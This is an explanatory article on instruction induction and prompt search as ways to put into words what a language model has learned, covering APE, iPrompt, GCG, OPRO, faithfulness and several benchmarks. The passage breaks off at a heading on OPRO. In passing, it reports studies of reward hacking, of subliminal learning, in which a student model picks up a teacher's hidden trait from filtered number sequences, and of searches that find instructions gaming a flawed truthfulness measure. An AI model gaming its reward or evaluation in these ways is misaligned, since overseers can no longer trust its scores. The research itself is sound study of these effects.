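# Prompt search and instruction induction as descriptions of what a language model has learned

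## What would it mean to put what a model has learned into words?

Instruction induction and prompt search both produce plain text that makes a language model perform a task. In instruction induction, a model receives a few worked examples and writes an instruction that would turn each input into its output. In prompt search, a program generates many candidate instructions, tries each on data, and keeps or revises the ones that work best. Most people use these methods to get better scores. A smaller group of researchers studies the resulting text because a sentence that makes a model behave in a certain way may also describe something about the model, or about the data behind it.

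### Prediction, prompts and weights

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each token is given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps, a decomposition that the survey *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (2024) takes as its starting point:

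p(the cat sat) = p(the) × p(cat | the) × p(sat | the cat)

To generate text, a program picks the next token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine its predictions. Much of the early work in this field relied on GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters.

A prompt is text placed before or around an input to change what the model outputs. A system prompt is the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. A prompt can state a task or give demonstrations, each of which pairs an input with its correct output. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 demonstrations followed by one new input, and the model did the task "simply by predicting what comes next". They called this in-context learning. The weights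 do not change, so whatever the model picks up from the demonstrations is lost when the prompt is removed. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) leans towards recognition, and describes in-context learning as a way to activate knowledge from pre-training.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights through further training with a particular dataset or reward. It usually minimises the loss, which is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the recorded outputs. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the total before averaging, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so a lower loss means a better fit.

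A soft prompt is something between a written prompt and fine-tuning. Before a model processes a token, it converts the token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) trained a few such vectors directly while keeping the model's own weights frozen. For a model of 11 billion parameters, a soft prompt five tokens long has only 20,480 numbers to train. With a model that large, soft prompts matched full fine-tuning on a standard set of language tasks. But the vectors need not correspond to any words, and Lester and colleagues could not interpret most of what they had trained.

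### A prompt in place of a change in the weights

Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* that no person can inspect billions of parameters one by one. For many commercial models, outsiders cannot see the weights at all. Testing a model's behaviour can also miss things. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that standard evaluations cover only the behaviours their designers had in mind, so they miss changes that nobody expected. An English sentence describing what the model has learned helps with both problems, because anyone can think up a new input, work out what the model should do if the sentence is right, and then run the model.

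The idea common to the methods in this field is to let a prompt do the work of a weight change. Write θ for the weights, s for the prompt, and (x, y) for an input and its recorded output. The loss depends on both θ and s:

L(θ, s) = average over the data of −log p_θ(y | x, s)

Ordinary fine-tuning holds s fixed and adjusts θ. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, hold θ fixed and look for an s that makes the same loss small. Any s they find is a text that pushes the original model towards the behaviour fine-tuning would have produced, which makes it a candidate description of what the data teach. Other methods replace the loss with accuracy or a reward, but still search for s with θ fixed. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, call training "legible learning" when its updates end up in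 a human-readable form.

Is it reasonable to expect a text to stand in for a change in the weights? There is good evidence for the reverse, that a change in the weights can stand in for a prompt. Context distillation, which *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) described, trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) applied it to instructions, explanations and concrete training examples, and *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trains the student model on responses it generated without the prompt.

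*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports a weight update meant to replace the phrase "Let's think step by step" on grade-school word problems. The unedited model solved 40.8% of held-out problems without the phrase and 59.0% with it. The updated model solved 59.1% without the phrase, and adding it brought no further gain (58.4%). This suggests that the update and the phrase have much the same effect, though equal accuracy does not prove that they work the same way inside the model.

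Prompting and fine-tuning do not always have the same effects. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers gave models a belief either by fine-tuning or by putting a statement or persona description in the prompt. The prompt reproduced the effects of fine-tuning on behaviour in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model; in the other two, only fine-tuning worked. Conversely, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025), in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, note that a model with new information in its prompt can generalise from a single example and draw inferences that standard fine-tuning on the same information does not produce. An arbitrary change to billions of weights may also have no short English equivalent, and Biddulph and Carroll suspect that some strategies are inherently hard to put into natural language.

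Another limit is that a prompt found in this way describes only a difference from the starting model. If that model already does something unprompted, mentioning it in the prompt gains nothing. Biddulph and Carroll ran into this when they looked for prompts that would expose reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through a flaw in the reward function instead of doing the intended task. If a model already hacks without being told to, the best prompt may not mention the hack. A prompt that omits a behaviour is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

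### What the text is a description of

Singh, Inala and colleagues define the interpretation of language models as extracting relevant knowledge about relationships "either contained in data or learned by the model". The definition covers everything in this field, but the distinction between data and model matters because a text may be true of a dataset and false of the model, or the reverse. It also helps to distinguish between what a model picks up from its prompt and what it learns in training.

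The words could describe a pattern in a dataset. In *iPrompt*, Singh, Morris and colleagues (2022) gave a program pairs of numbers with their sums, such as 2 and 5 with 7, to recover the sentence "Add the inputs" or a synonym. Whether that sentence is right about the pairs doesn't depend on which model produced it; the model is a tool for finding it. But several sentences can be right at once. *Instruction Induction* (Honovich, Shaham and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a single demonstration with the input "The coffee is too hot" and the output "The, too, hot". The rule could be to write the words that contain the letter T or the words with three letters. More examples usually show which rule is correct.

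**What a model infers from demonstrations.** When demonstrations fit two rules equally well, the model still has to answer the next input. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) built prompts of 16 demonstrations on which two rules agreed perfectly. In one prompt, every review labelled 1 was a positive film review, and every review labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review. They then tested the model on inputs where the rules disagree, such as a positive restaurant review. GPT-3 strongly favoured sentiment over topic, so "label by topic" fits the demonstrations but doesn't describe what GPT-3 inferred from them.

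This inference leaves a trace inside the model called a function vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that represents the task. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues at Saarland University (2026) extract this vector from a prompt with demonstrations. When they add it to a run without demonstrations, the model can carry out the task. They find that the vector is roughly a weighted sum of contributions from the individual demonstrations, and that when some demonstrations fit two rules, the model gives more weight to those that fit only one. So there is a fact about what the model inferred, beyond the facts about the examples, but it is not expressed in words.

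A description of the training data can miss what training has put into a model's weights. In subliminal learning, for example, a model acquires a trait from data that do not appear to contain it. The experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) begins with a teacher model whose system prompt opens "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." The teacher writes sequences of numbers, and a filter discards any completion that contains anything other than three-digit numbers and separators. A second model, the student, trains on 10,000 of these sequences and never sees the system prompt. When asked afterwards for its favourite animal, the student may name the cat. The effect does not occur in every model, though *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in eight further fine-tuning tasks. "Continue the sequence with three-digit numbers" accurately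 describes the dataset, but the student's new behaviour is better described as "love cats", which a person could not infer from reading the numbers.

### Readable, effective, faithful

A text is readable if a person can understand it. It is effective if it scores well as a prompt, meaning the target model produces the recorded outputs when given the text. It is faithful if it predicts what the model under study does, including its errors and its behaviour on new inputs. People often assume that a text with one of these properties also has another, and an invented example shows why they should not.

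Suppose a city council's clerks have marked half the letters in an archive "urgent" and half "routine", based on their content. Residents with burst pipes nearly always ended their letters with an exclamation mark, and residents with questions about opening hours did not. The council fine-tunes a small model on the archive, and the model comes to rely only on the exclamation mark. An analyst has three candidate texts for describing this model. To measure effectiveness, she prompts the original model, before fine-tuning, with each text and counts how often it agrees with the clerks on 100 held-out letters from the archive. To measure faithfulness, she uses 100 odd letters, such as cheerful thank-you notes with an exclamation mark and calm reports of a gas leak without one, and counts how often each text leads to the same answer as the fine-tuned model's.

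| Candidate text | Readable | Agreement with the clerks, 100 archive letters | Agreement with the fine-tuned model, 100 odd letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Mark the letter urgent if someone is in danger or a service has failed." | yes | 95 | 4 |
| "Mark the letter urgent if it ends with an exclamation mark." | yes | 55 | 98 |
| "ferry)) null Tuesday !! whose ;; ledger" | no | 94 | 97 |

The sentence about danger is readable and effective but unfaithful. It describes what the clerks did and would mislead anyone who relied on it to predict the model's behavior.

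The sentence about the exclamation mark is readable, and it is faithful because a person who applies it by hand gets the fine-tuned model's answers nearly every time. It fails as a prompt because the original model in this story is bad at checking the last character of a letter and marks almost every letter urgent. Real models have similar weaknesses. In the iPrompt experiments, Singh and colleagues found many tasks on which the model scored poorly even with the correct prompt. On such tasks, a search that ranks prompts by score will tend to miss the correct one.

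The string of junk is effective and faithful, since the original model with that string in front of its input behaves like the fine-tuned one, mistakes included. But the string doesn't explain that behaviour to the analyst, who can only find out what it predicts by running the model with it.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, draw a similar distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that sounds right but does not reflect how the model reached its prediction. Two of their practical conclusions apply to the council's letters. People should not judge faithfulness by eye, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. They also should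 not test it against correct answers, because an explanation has to account for the model's wrong predictions too. The clerks' labels are correct answers, which is why the sentence about danger did so well against them. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, and they doubt that anyone will ever find a perfectly faithful explanation.

Their notion is stricter than the one in the council example in that they want an explanation to reflect the model's reasoning process. Predicting behaviour only requires getting the outputs right, and two different processes can give the same outputs. But a text that gets the outputs wrong cannot be a correct account of the process, so prediction is a sensible first test.

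The same separation appears in real searches. Hu and colleagues tried several methods on number sequences from teachers that had been told to love one of four animals. Averaged over the four, the loss was 0.523 with no prompt and 0.410 with the teacher's true prompt. GCG, a method that uses gradients to choose token swaps, reached 0.470, closing nearly half of that gap. Its text for the cat data begins "as fungal NK Willow school". GCG's prompts made the model name the right animal only 7% of the time, against 4% with no prompt and 98% with the true one. For the same cat data, OPRO, in which a language model proposes the candidates, produced a readable text that opens "You are a strict numeric puzzle solver" and sounds like a fair summary of the numbers. OPRO's average loss was 0.551, worse than with no prompt, and none of its 20 prompts named the animal.

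## Can a language model state the rule behind a few examples?

The most direct way to get a description in words is to ask the model for one. Large models could often carry out a task through in-context learning, and Honovich and colleagues introduced instruction induction in 2022 to test whether they could also describe the task.

### A puzzle about a friend

The prompt presents the task as a puzzle, and people were also tested with this wording. It begins "I gave a friend an instruction and five inputs." It then says that the friend wrote an output for every input, lists the five pairs, and ends with "The instruction was", which the model has to complete. One set of pairs turned casual English into polite English, with "Sorry I messed up" becoming "I apologise for my wrongdoings", and the model continued with "translate the inputs into more formal language". The format suits a model that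 only predicts the next words, because an instruction is the natural continuation of the text.

The study covered 24 tasks. Some concern spelling and grammar, such as giving a word's first letter, forming a plural or putting a sentence into the passive. Others need knowledge or judgement, such as translating a word into Spanish, naming the larger of two animals or rating how similar two sentences are. For each task, the researchers drew 100 random sets of five demonstrations, so each model wrote 100 instructions per task. They set aside other input-output pairs to test those instructions.

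College-educated English speakers worked on the same puzzles. Some wrote the reference instructions, and the researchers discarded the incorrect ones. A separate control group provided the human baseline. In 23 of the 24 tasks, at least four out of five people in that group described the task correctly, so five demonstrations are usually enough for a person. The exception was the larger-animal task, which only two in five got right.

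### Scoring an instruction by running it

One of the study's two measures, BERTScore, compares the wording of an instruction with that of the human references by representing the words of each text as vectors and measuring how closely the two sets match. An uninformative instruction can still earn some credit. The original GPT-3 fairly often produced "Write an output for every input", which fits any task but overlaps with the references because it is phrased as an instruction.

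The other measure, execution accuracy, was new. A model receives the instruction and a new input, with no demonstrations, and the researchers check its answer. For an instruction I and a task T with N held-out pairs (x_n, y_n):

execution accuracy(I) = (1/N) × sum over n of Score_T(I(x_n), y_n)

Here I(x_n) is the model's answer to input x_n under instruction I, and Score_T is the task's scoring function, which usually gives 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. If the instruction is "Write the plural form of the given word" and the input is "cat", the model scores 1 for "cats". N was 100 for each task.

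The models came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family in four sizes, each with an original version and an "Instruct" version that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Below, "InstructGPT" means the largest Instruct version, which carried out the instructions in every row of the table.

| Who wrote the instructions | BERTScore | Execution accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People (control group) | 60.0 | 66.4 |
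| InstructGPT | 44.4 | 43.6 |
| Instruct version, one size smaller | 10.7 | 8.8 |
| Original GPT-3, largest size | 14.6 | 6.5 |
| Original GPT-3, one size smaller | 13.9 | 7.9 |

Instructions written by people had an execution accuracy of 66.4. InstructGPT's reached about two thirds of that figure overall, and at least three quarters of the human figure on half of the tasks. No other model reached 9. Neither size nor training on instructions was enough alone, so Honovich and colleagues concluded that the ability emerges only when a model has both. The human score was not higher partly because InstructGPT is bad at some of the tasks. Even with five demonstrations, it found an accepted synonym only 12% of the time.

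Later in 2022, a search method called APE improved scores on the same 24 tasks by trying many candidate instructions. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports that small models such as Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini still struggle to derive effective instructions from examples.

### Right answers from a wrong rule

InstructGPT's most common instruction for plurals was "Add 's' to the end of each word", which works for "cat" and "table" but not for "life" or "box". The instruction still did well as a prompt because the model executing it often ignored its wording, for example by writing "lives" when the input was "life".

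On the passive task, 98% of InstructGPT's instructions were to reverse the order of the subject and the object. That turns "The authors supported the scientist" into "The scientist supported the authors", which changes the meaning and is still in the active voice. The original GPT-3 scored higher on this task with instructions that had nothing to do with it. About a quarter of them were "The friend wrote the following output:", which apparently led the executing model to rephrase sentences in the passive. For antonyms, 60% of InstructGPT's instructions were "Reverse the input", and the executing model spelled the words backwards.

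With five demonstrations in the prompt, InstructGPT got 100% of the passives and 83% of the antonyms right, but it couldn't reliably describe the tasks.

These cases also show that the measure is circular, because InstructGPT both wrote the instructions and carried them out. Honovich and colleagues acknowledged that this might favour its own writing, but they kept the arrangement because no other model they tried followed instructions as well. A high score therefore shows only that the model can recover the task from its own sentence. If it both writes and reads "add an s" to mean "make it plural", the instruction gets credit for knowledge it doesn't contain, since someone who followed it literally would turn "life" into "lifes". The model can also misread its own instructions, as it did with "Reverse the input", which it had written for antonyms.

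Running the human instructions through InstructGPT gives a useful baseline but does not remove the bias. Using a different model to execute the instructions would help, as would comparing the model's stated rule with the true one. That comparison is possible when the researchers invented the rule themselves, and several later benchmarks make it.

### When more than one rule fits

"Add an s" is a reasonable answer given the evidence. If nine in ten nouns form their plural with a plain "s", a random set of five has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of containing no exception. In such a set, "add an s" fits the examples as well as the correct rule, "write the plural".

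Honovich and colleagues' coffee example is ambiguous in the same way, since "The, too, hot" could be the words containing a T or the words with three letters. A further demonstration with the input "Two cats sat down" would distinguish the two rules, because the output would be "Two, cats, sat" under the letter rule and "Two, sat" under the length rule. Honovich and colleagues found that five demonstrations usually resolved the ambiguity in their tasks. More are needed when two rules disagree only on rare inputs. With the nouns above, it would take 29 random demonstrations to bring the chance of seeing no exception below 5%.

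When several rules fit the same examples, people choose the one that seems most natural to them, and models do not always choose the same one. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models 480 puzzles in which a hidden rule transforms a grid of coloured cells. The models had to produce the transformed grid and state the rule, and the researchers classified each stated rule by hand. The intended rule for one puzzle was "return the colour in the middle", but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 stated a rule of finding the least frequent values, sorting them and returning the second smallest. That rule fits all the demonstrations and happened to give the right answer on the test grid.

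OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles in text form when it could run Python, slightly more than the 73% that people solved. But for about 27% of its correct grids, the rule it stated was unintended or wrong, compared with about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. The comparison with people is rough because they saw colours while the models saw digits, which can be sorted by size, and because about 19% of people's rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. These results don't show whether a model follows the rule it states.

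*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) lets models test their hypotheses about a rule by proposing new examples. In each of 100 games, the model is shown three items that fit a hidden rule, such as three vertebrates when the rule is "animals". On each of up to 20 turns, it states a hypothesis, proposes three more items and is told whether they fit. If its hypothesis is "vertebrates" and it proposes only vertebrates, it will always be told that they fit. To find out that the rule is broader, it has to propose an animal that isn't a vertebrate, such as a beetle.

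OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat found the rule in 75% of games. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the models that do not reason at length before answering, found it in 41%. Models that mostly proposed items they expected to fit did worse; the rank correlation between that habit and success was −0.78. This design is also circular, because each model refereed its own games. Bertolazzi and colleagues compared a sample of the rulings with a human annotator's and found that most models were right 85% to 95% of the time. Referee errors had no clear effect on who won, so the gap between models seems to come from how they tested their hypotheses.

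### When the examples settle the rule

A model may fail to state the intended rule because the examples fit several rules, so some benchmarks make sure that only one fits. In *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025), the rules rewrite strings of letters. One rule changes "a" to "b" whenever it follows a "b". Given that only the preceding letter matters, six strings are enough to identify this rule: "ba" becomes "bb", while "a", "b", "aa", "ab" and "bb" stay as they are. An ordinary algorithm can quickly recover any rule of this kind from enough data. Hua and colleagues found that even o3-mini, an advanced model at the time, struggled with such rules.

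Newer models still had trouble in *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026), a text adventure in which a warrior must choose the right weapon to defeat a guardian. A hidden rule determines the right weapon from the guardian's class and role. The model read accounts of earlier fights that contained enough information to recover the rule, mixed with four accounts that followed no pattern. Zheng and colleagues then asked it to describe the rule in its own words. Another language model graded each description 0 (wrong), 0.5 (partly right) or 1 (right), and two human raters agreed with its grades about as well as they agreed with each other. The table gives the average grades for four rules.

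| Hidden rule | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-Flash | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class and role each add to the weapon's size | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Class sets the size, role sets the colour | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Class decides whether role sets the size or the colour | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Class sets the size, except that one role overrides it | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

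The best model matched people when each trait controlled one thing, but did much worse than people when one trait changed what the other meant. In four other tasks, the rule governed which steps the warrior must take and in what order. Across all eight tasks, people averaged 0.71 and GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest model, averaged 0.41. Some models did better at the task than at describing it, as InstructGPT did with passive sentences. Gemini-3.1-Flash got no credit for its statement of the override rule but often found the right weapon within a few attempts.

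These scores probably understate what the strongest models of 2026 can do. All six models in the study were open models or cheaper versions of commercial ones, and Zheng and colleagues capped each response at 512 tokens, which left little room to work through the evidence. The human average comes from only seven people.

*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) breaks artificial rules into parts to see what models get wrong when they state a rule. Each rule depends on a few attributes that can be low, medium or high, and 100 or 200 demonstrations are enough to identify it uniquely. Four older open models often labelled new cases correctly but rarely stated the complete rule. They tended to include values and conditions that didn't belong. If only a high temperature mattered, for example, a model might list "medium or high temperature" and add a condition on humidity. Letting the models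 reason first did not reliably help. Training them to state such rules did, and the improvement carried over to rules that combined their conditions in ways the training had not covered. This suggests the weakness comes at least partly from a lack of training on the task.

### Working out a rule or remembering it

A model can also give the right rule without working it out from the examples. Most of the 24 tasks from 2022 are familiar, and a model trained on a lot of text about plurals and translation may need the examples only to identify the task.

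Zhang, Aycock and Miyao (2026), in *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning*, tried to separate the two. They showed models sentences in an unnamed language with English translations and asked about its grammar, for example whether numerals come before or after nouns. The models chose from a list of answers rather than writing the rule. From only 16 sentence pairs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could name 80% of the 195 languages, and two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, could name 66% and 59%. Shuffling the translations so that they no longer matched the sentences should prevent models from working out the grammar, but with up to 128 pairs, it changed the open models' accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points.

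Zhang and colleagues then disguised the languages with a cipher, which made them almost impossible to recognise. Now the translations mattered, and shuffling 128 pairs lowered the open models' scores by 5 to 6 points. Much of the benefit, however, came from applying the known language's grammar to the unknown one. When the translations were in Japanese, which puts the verb last, Gemma 4 wrongly classified 74% of the languages that do not put the verb last as verb-final, compared with 15% when it had no translations. The researchers also tested 24 real languages, without a cipher, that none of the models could identify. Neither open model did better on these than always giving the answer most common among the world's languages.

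## How does a search find a better instruction?

Prompt search tests the instructions a model writes for a task and keeps the best. InstructGPT's most common instruction for antonyms was "Reverse the input", but a model that writes 100 instructions for a task usually writes some better ones too.

All the methods below look for the prompt s with the highest expected score on input-output pairs:

s* = the s that maximises E_(x, y) [ f(s, x, y) ]

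E is the average over all the pairs the task could produce. The program estimates this average from the pairs it has. If the score f is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, its average is the execution accuracy. If f is log p_θ(y | x, s), the best prompt minimises the loss L(θ, s).

No program can try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 1.6 × 10²⁸ strings of just six tokens. The methods therefore use a language model, the proposer, to suggest candidates worth trying. They differ mainly in the information they give the proposer, which has a large effect on what the winning text looks like.

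### APE: many guesses and a test

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which works in four steps.

1. **Propose.** The proposer reads a few demonstrations and writes a set of instructions, 50 by default. It can complete the same puzzle about a friend that Honovich and colleagues used. A model that can fill gaps can instead complete "I instructed my friend to" followed by a blank, so that the instruction comes before the examples.
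2. **Score.** The target model runs every instruction on a small part of the training data. Zhou and colleagues tried both execution accuracy and log-probability, and made accuracy the default because it agreed better with results on test data.
3. **Filter.** Instructions above a threshold go on to a fresh part of the data, and the program updates their average scores. This repeats until only a few are left, and those run on the whole training set. Bad candidates therefore cost little.
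4. **Resample (optional).** The proposer writes variations on the best instructions, keeping their meaning, and the program scores these as well.

On the 24 instruction-induction tasks, with InstructGPT as the target, APE's instructions scored 0.810 and human instructions scored 0.749. These scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results. APE also beat the method without a search on every task.

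The improvement came from generating more candidate instructions in the first step. Accuracy rose as the number of candidates went from 4 to 128, with smaller gains at the higher numbers, and reached the human level at 64. Resampling added little. The average quality of the candidates stopped improving after about three rounds, and the top instruction usually stayed the same, so Zhou and colleagues left resampling out by default.

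Some of the winning instructions are much better descriptions than those in the 2022 study of instruction induction. Others are not.

| Task | Best instruction found by APE | Accuracy on test inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plural | "pluralize the word." | 1.00 |
| Passive | "use the word 'by' after the verb in the passive voice." | 1.00 |
| Antonym | "to write the opposite of the word given." | 0.83 |
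| English to German | "to use the German cognate for each word." | 0.82 |
| Rhyme | return the word with its first letter capitalised (paraphrased) | 1.00 |

The first three replace "Add 's'", the swapped subject and object, and "Reverse the input". The German instruction is wrong because a cognate is a word with a shared origin, and "Hund", the German for "dog", is unrelated to the English word. InstructGPT seems to have translated the words anyway.

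The rhyme instruction scores well because every word rhymes with itself, so a model that repeats its input gets full marks. Four of the five instructions that APE selected for this task had that effect, while a direct request for a rhyming word scored only 0.55. When Zhou and colleagues put ordinary demonstrations of rhymes after the capitalising instruction, its accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.03. The search had found a rule that scored well but was not the one behind the examples.

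Something similar happened on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Zhou and colleagues searched for instructions that would make InstructGPT's answers true, and the best ones told it to avoid topics such as politics or to decline to answer. With one of them, 95% of the answers were true but only 22% were informative. This instruction is a poor description of how to be truthful, but it reveals a weakness in the measure. Researchers have since run a newer optimiser, GEPA, on flawed rewards to look for such exploits.

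Zhou and colleagues found that APE's instructions could use up to ten times fewer tokens than five demonstrations, and they describe APE as condensing the demonstrations into an instruction. Not every proposer does this. When OPT-175B, an open model from Meta, proposed the instructions, its best "instruction" for the passive was mostly a string of passive sentences, and it scored 1.00. A search that selects only for accuracy does not favor a stated rule over a few more examples that score as well.

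The instructions also worked better for some models than for others. Accuracy dropped considerably when the original GPT-3 used InstructGPT's instructions, and when InstructGPT used GPT-3's. GPT-3 did better with its own unintuitive instructions than with ones written by people. An instruction that described only the task should help any model able to read it, so part of what APE finds must concern the target model.

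### iPrompt: a search for an explanation

Singh, Morris and colleagues built iPrompt in the same year to explain data, with the score as a means to that end. iPrompt scores candidates by log-probability and allows only fluent text, so a language model writes every candidate from left to right.

Singh and colleagues illustrate the method with their addition task. The proposer reads worked sums and writes several candidate instructions. The program ranks them by the probability the target model gives to the right answers and keeps the best few. It then cuts each of these at a random point, and the proposer writes new endings. The table shows one round, with candidates taken from their illustration and probabilities invented for this example.

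| Candidate | Probability of "7" for 2 and 5 | Probability of "4" for 3 and 1 | Average log-probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return the output | 0.05 | 0.08 | −2.76 |
| Compute the output | 0.06 | 0.10 | −2.56 |
| Combine the numbers | 0.20 | 0.30 | −1.41 |
| Sum in order | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.98 |
| *New endings:* | | | |
| Combine both arguments | 0.25 | 0.30 | −1.30 |
| Sum all inputs | 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.32 |
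| Sum the numbers | 0.80 | 0.85 | −0.19 |

The program keeps "Combine the numbers" and "Sum in order" and cuts them back to "Combine" and "Sum". Two of the new endings beat everything in the first batch, and "Sum the numbers" leads going into the next round. In the experiments, each step kept eight candidates and gave each four new endings. The program also added some new proposals and made each candidate start with a different token, so that the search would not settle on one phrase too early.

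Repeating these steps was essential in iPrompt, but not in APE. Singh and colleagues measured recovery with the mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the top-ranked prompt is correct, 1/2 if the first correct prompt comes second, and so on. Without repetition, the score on arithmetic tasks fell from 0.557 to 0.075. The difference probably has two causes. First, iPrompt's proposer was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, whose first guesses were much worse than InstructGPT's. Second, APE asks for variations with the same meaning, which cannot correct a wrong rule, while iPrompt generates new endings, which can turn "Sum in order" into a different instruction.

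The scoring step must also leave out the demonstrations. When Singh and colleagues included them, the same measure fell from 0.557 to 0.071. A model given worked examples can often do the task whatever the instruction is, so the score no longer separates good descriptions from bad ones.

### What iPrompt recovered

Singh and colleagues tested iPrompt on tasks with known answers, including ten arithmetic tasks, ten language tasks such as naming a country's capital, and 20 of Honovich and colleagues' tasks. They compared it with asking GPT-J once, without a search, and with AutoPrompt, an earlier method that uses gradients to swap individual tokens and usually produces unreadable strings.

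| Top prompt correct | iPrompt | AutoPrompt | GPT-J without a search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 60% | 13% | 3% |
| Language tasks | 37% | 7% | 1% |
| Instruction induction | 28% | 8% | 1% |

A prompt counts as "correct" if it merely contains a suitable keyword, which is a generous standard. For addition, iPrompt's top prompt was "Create a function named 'sum'", which counts because it contains "sum". Most prompts were only six tokens long, and many break off in the middle. Four doctoral students in machine learning also rated how accurate and interpretable the prompts were. On a scale normalised to 100, iPrompt averaged 60, 56 and 42 on the three collections, and AutoPrompt averaged 25 or less.

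Readable prompts also worked better on other models. Singh and colleagues tested the arithmetic prompts they had found with GPT-J on larger models. On GPT-3, accuracy was 62.1% with iPrompt's prompts, 40.8% with AutoPrompt's and 28.4% with no prompt. On a 20-billion-parameter open model, the figures were 54.4%, 23.2% and 8.5%. The two methods had been much closer on GPT-J itself, at 51.5% and 41.6%, so much of AutoPrompt's success depended on that particular model, whereas a phrase about squaring a number also helped other models. The language prompts transferred poorly, with 11.7% accuracy on GPT-3 compared with 37.6% for the correct prompts.

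Good transfer does not prove that a prompt describes the task, though. When GPT-3 ran them, iPrompt's prompts beat human-written ones on two of four sentiment datasets. In these experiments, the prompt came after the text to classify, and one of the best for film reviews was "This movie needs to be put up on my profile as my". It helps the model choose between "positive" and "negative" without describing the choice.

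The target model's ability also limits what the search can find. Even with the correct prompts, GPT-J got only 54% of the arithmetic inputs and 9% of the language inputs right. Singh and colleagues confirmed that the scoring model matters by replacing GPT-J with a 1.3-billion-parameter model in one role at a time. The mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.418 to 0.399 when the smaller model proposed prompts, and to 0.211 when it scored them. Weak proposals do less harm than weak scoring because the program can discard them.

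On harder data, the search sometimes found prompts that described the answer format instead of the rule. Singh and colleagues also ran iPrompt on a collection of datasets where the task was to say how two groups of texts differ, with "yes" and "no" as the answers. With Galactica, a model trained on scientific text, the top prompt was correct for only about 4% of the datasets, no better than without a search. Many of the prompts were about the labels, such as "sentence contains the word no".

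### Proteins and brain scans

Most of these tests had a known answer, but explanations are meant to find unknown ones. Singh and colleagues made some first attempts at this with scientific data. In one, they gave the language model Galactica the raw amino-acid sequences of two groups of proteins, one associated with the cell's cytoplasm and the other with membranes. The input contained no names, only sequences hundreds or thousands of letters long, each followed by "Yes" or "No".

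In 83% of runs, at least one of the top 20 prompts contained a relevant keyword, compared with 23% for a control search without the data. The keyword was rarely in the first suggestion, and it appeared in the top five in only 25% of runs. Another pair of groups, proteins that bind RNA and proteins that bind the energy-carrying molecule ATP, gave a weaker result of 33% against 23% for the top 20. A scientist would still need another way to pick out the useful idea from the list.

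The brain-imaging trial used recordings from one person who listened to about two hours of spoken stories. For each small region of the brain, the researchers fitted a model that predicted its activity from the words, then listed the 15 words that excited the region most. One list included "cardboard", "copper", "steel" and "wire". The researchers then used iPrompt to find a one-word name for each list's category. Across the 15 best-predicted regions, the most frequent names were "material", "colour", "surface", "text" and "fabric".

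Nobody knows the right answers in this case, so Singh and colleagues looked for indirect support. They used GPT-J to estimate how well each category fitted each region's word list and mapped the results onto the brain. Neighbouring regions had similar values, even though the method treated each region separately. This suggests that the categories reflect something real about the brain, but not that "material" is the best name for it, because a related category could also give a smooth map.

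### OPRO: showing the proposer the scores

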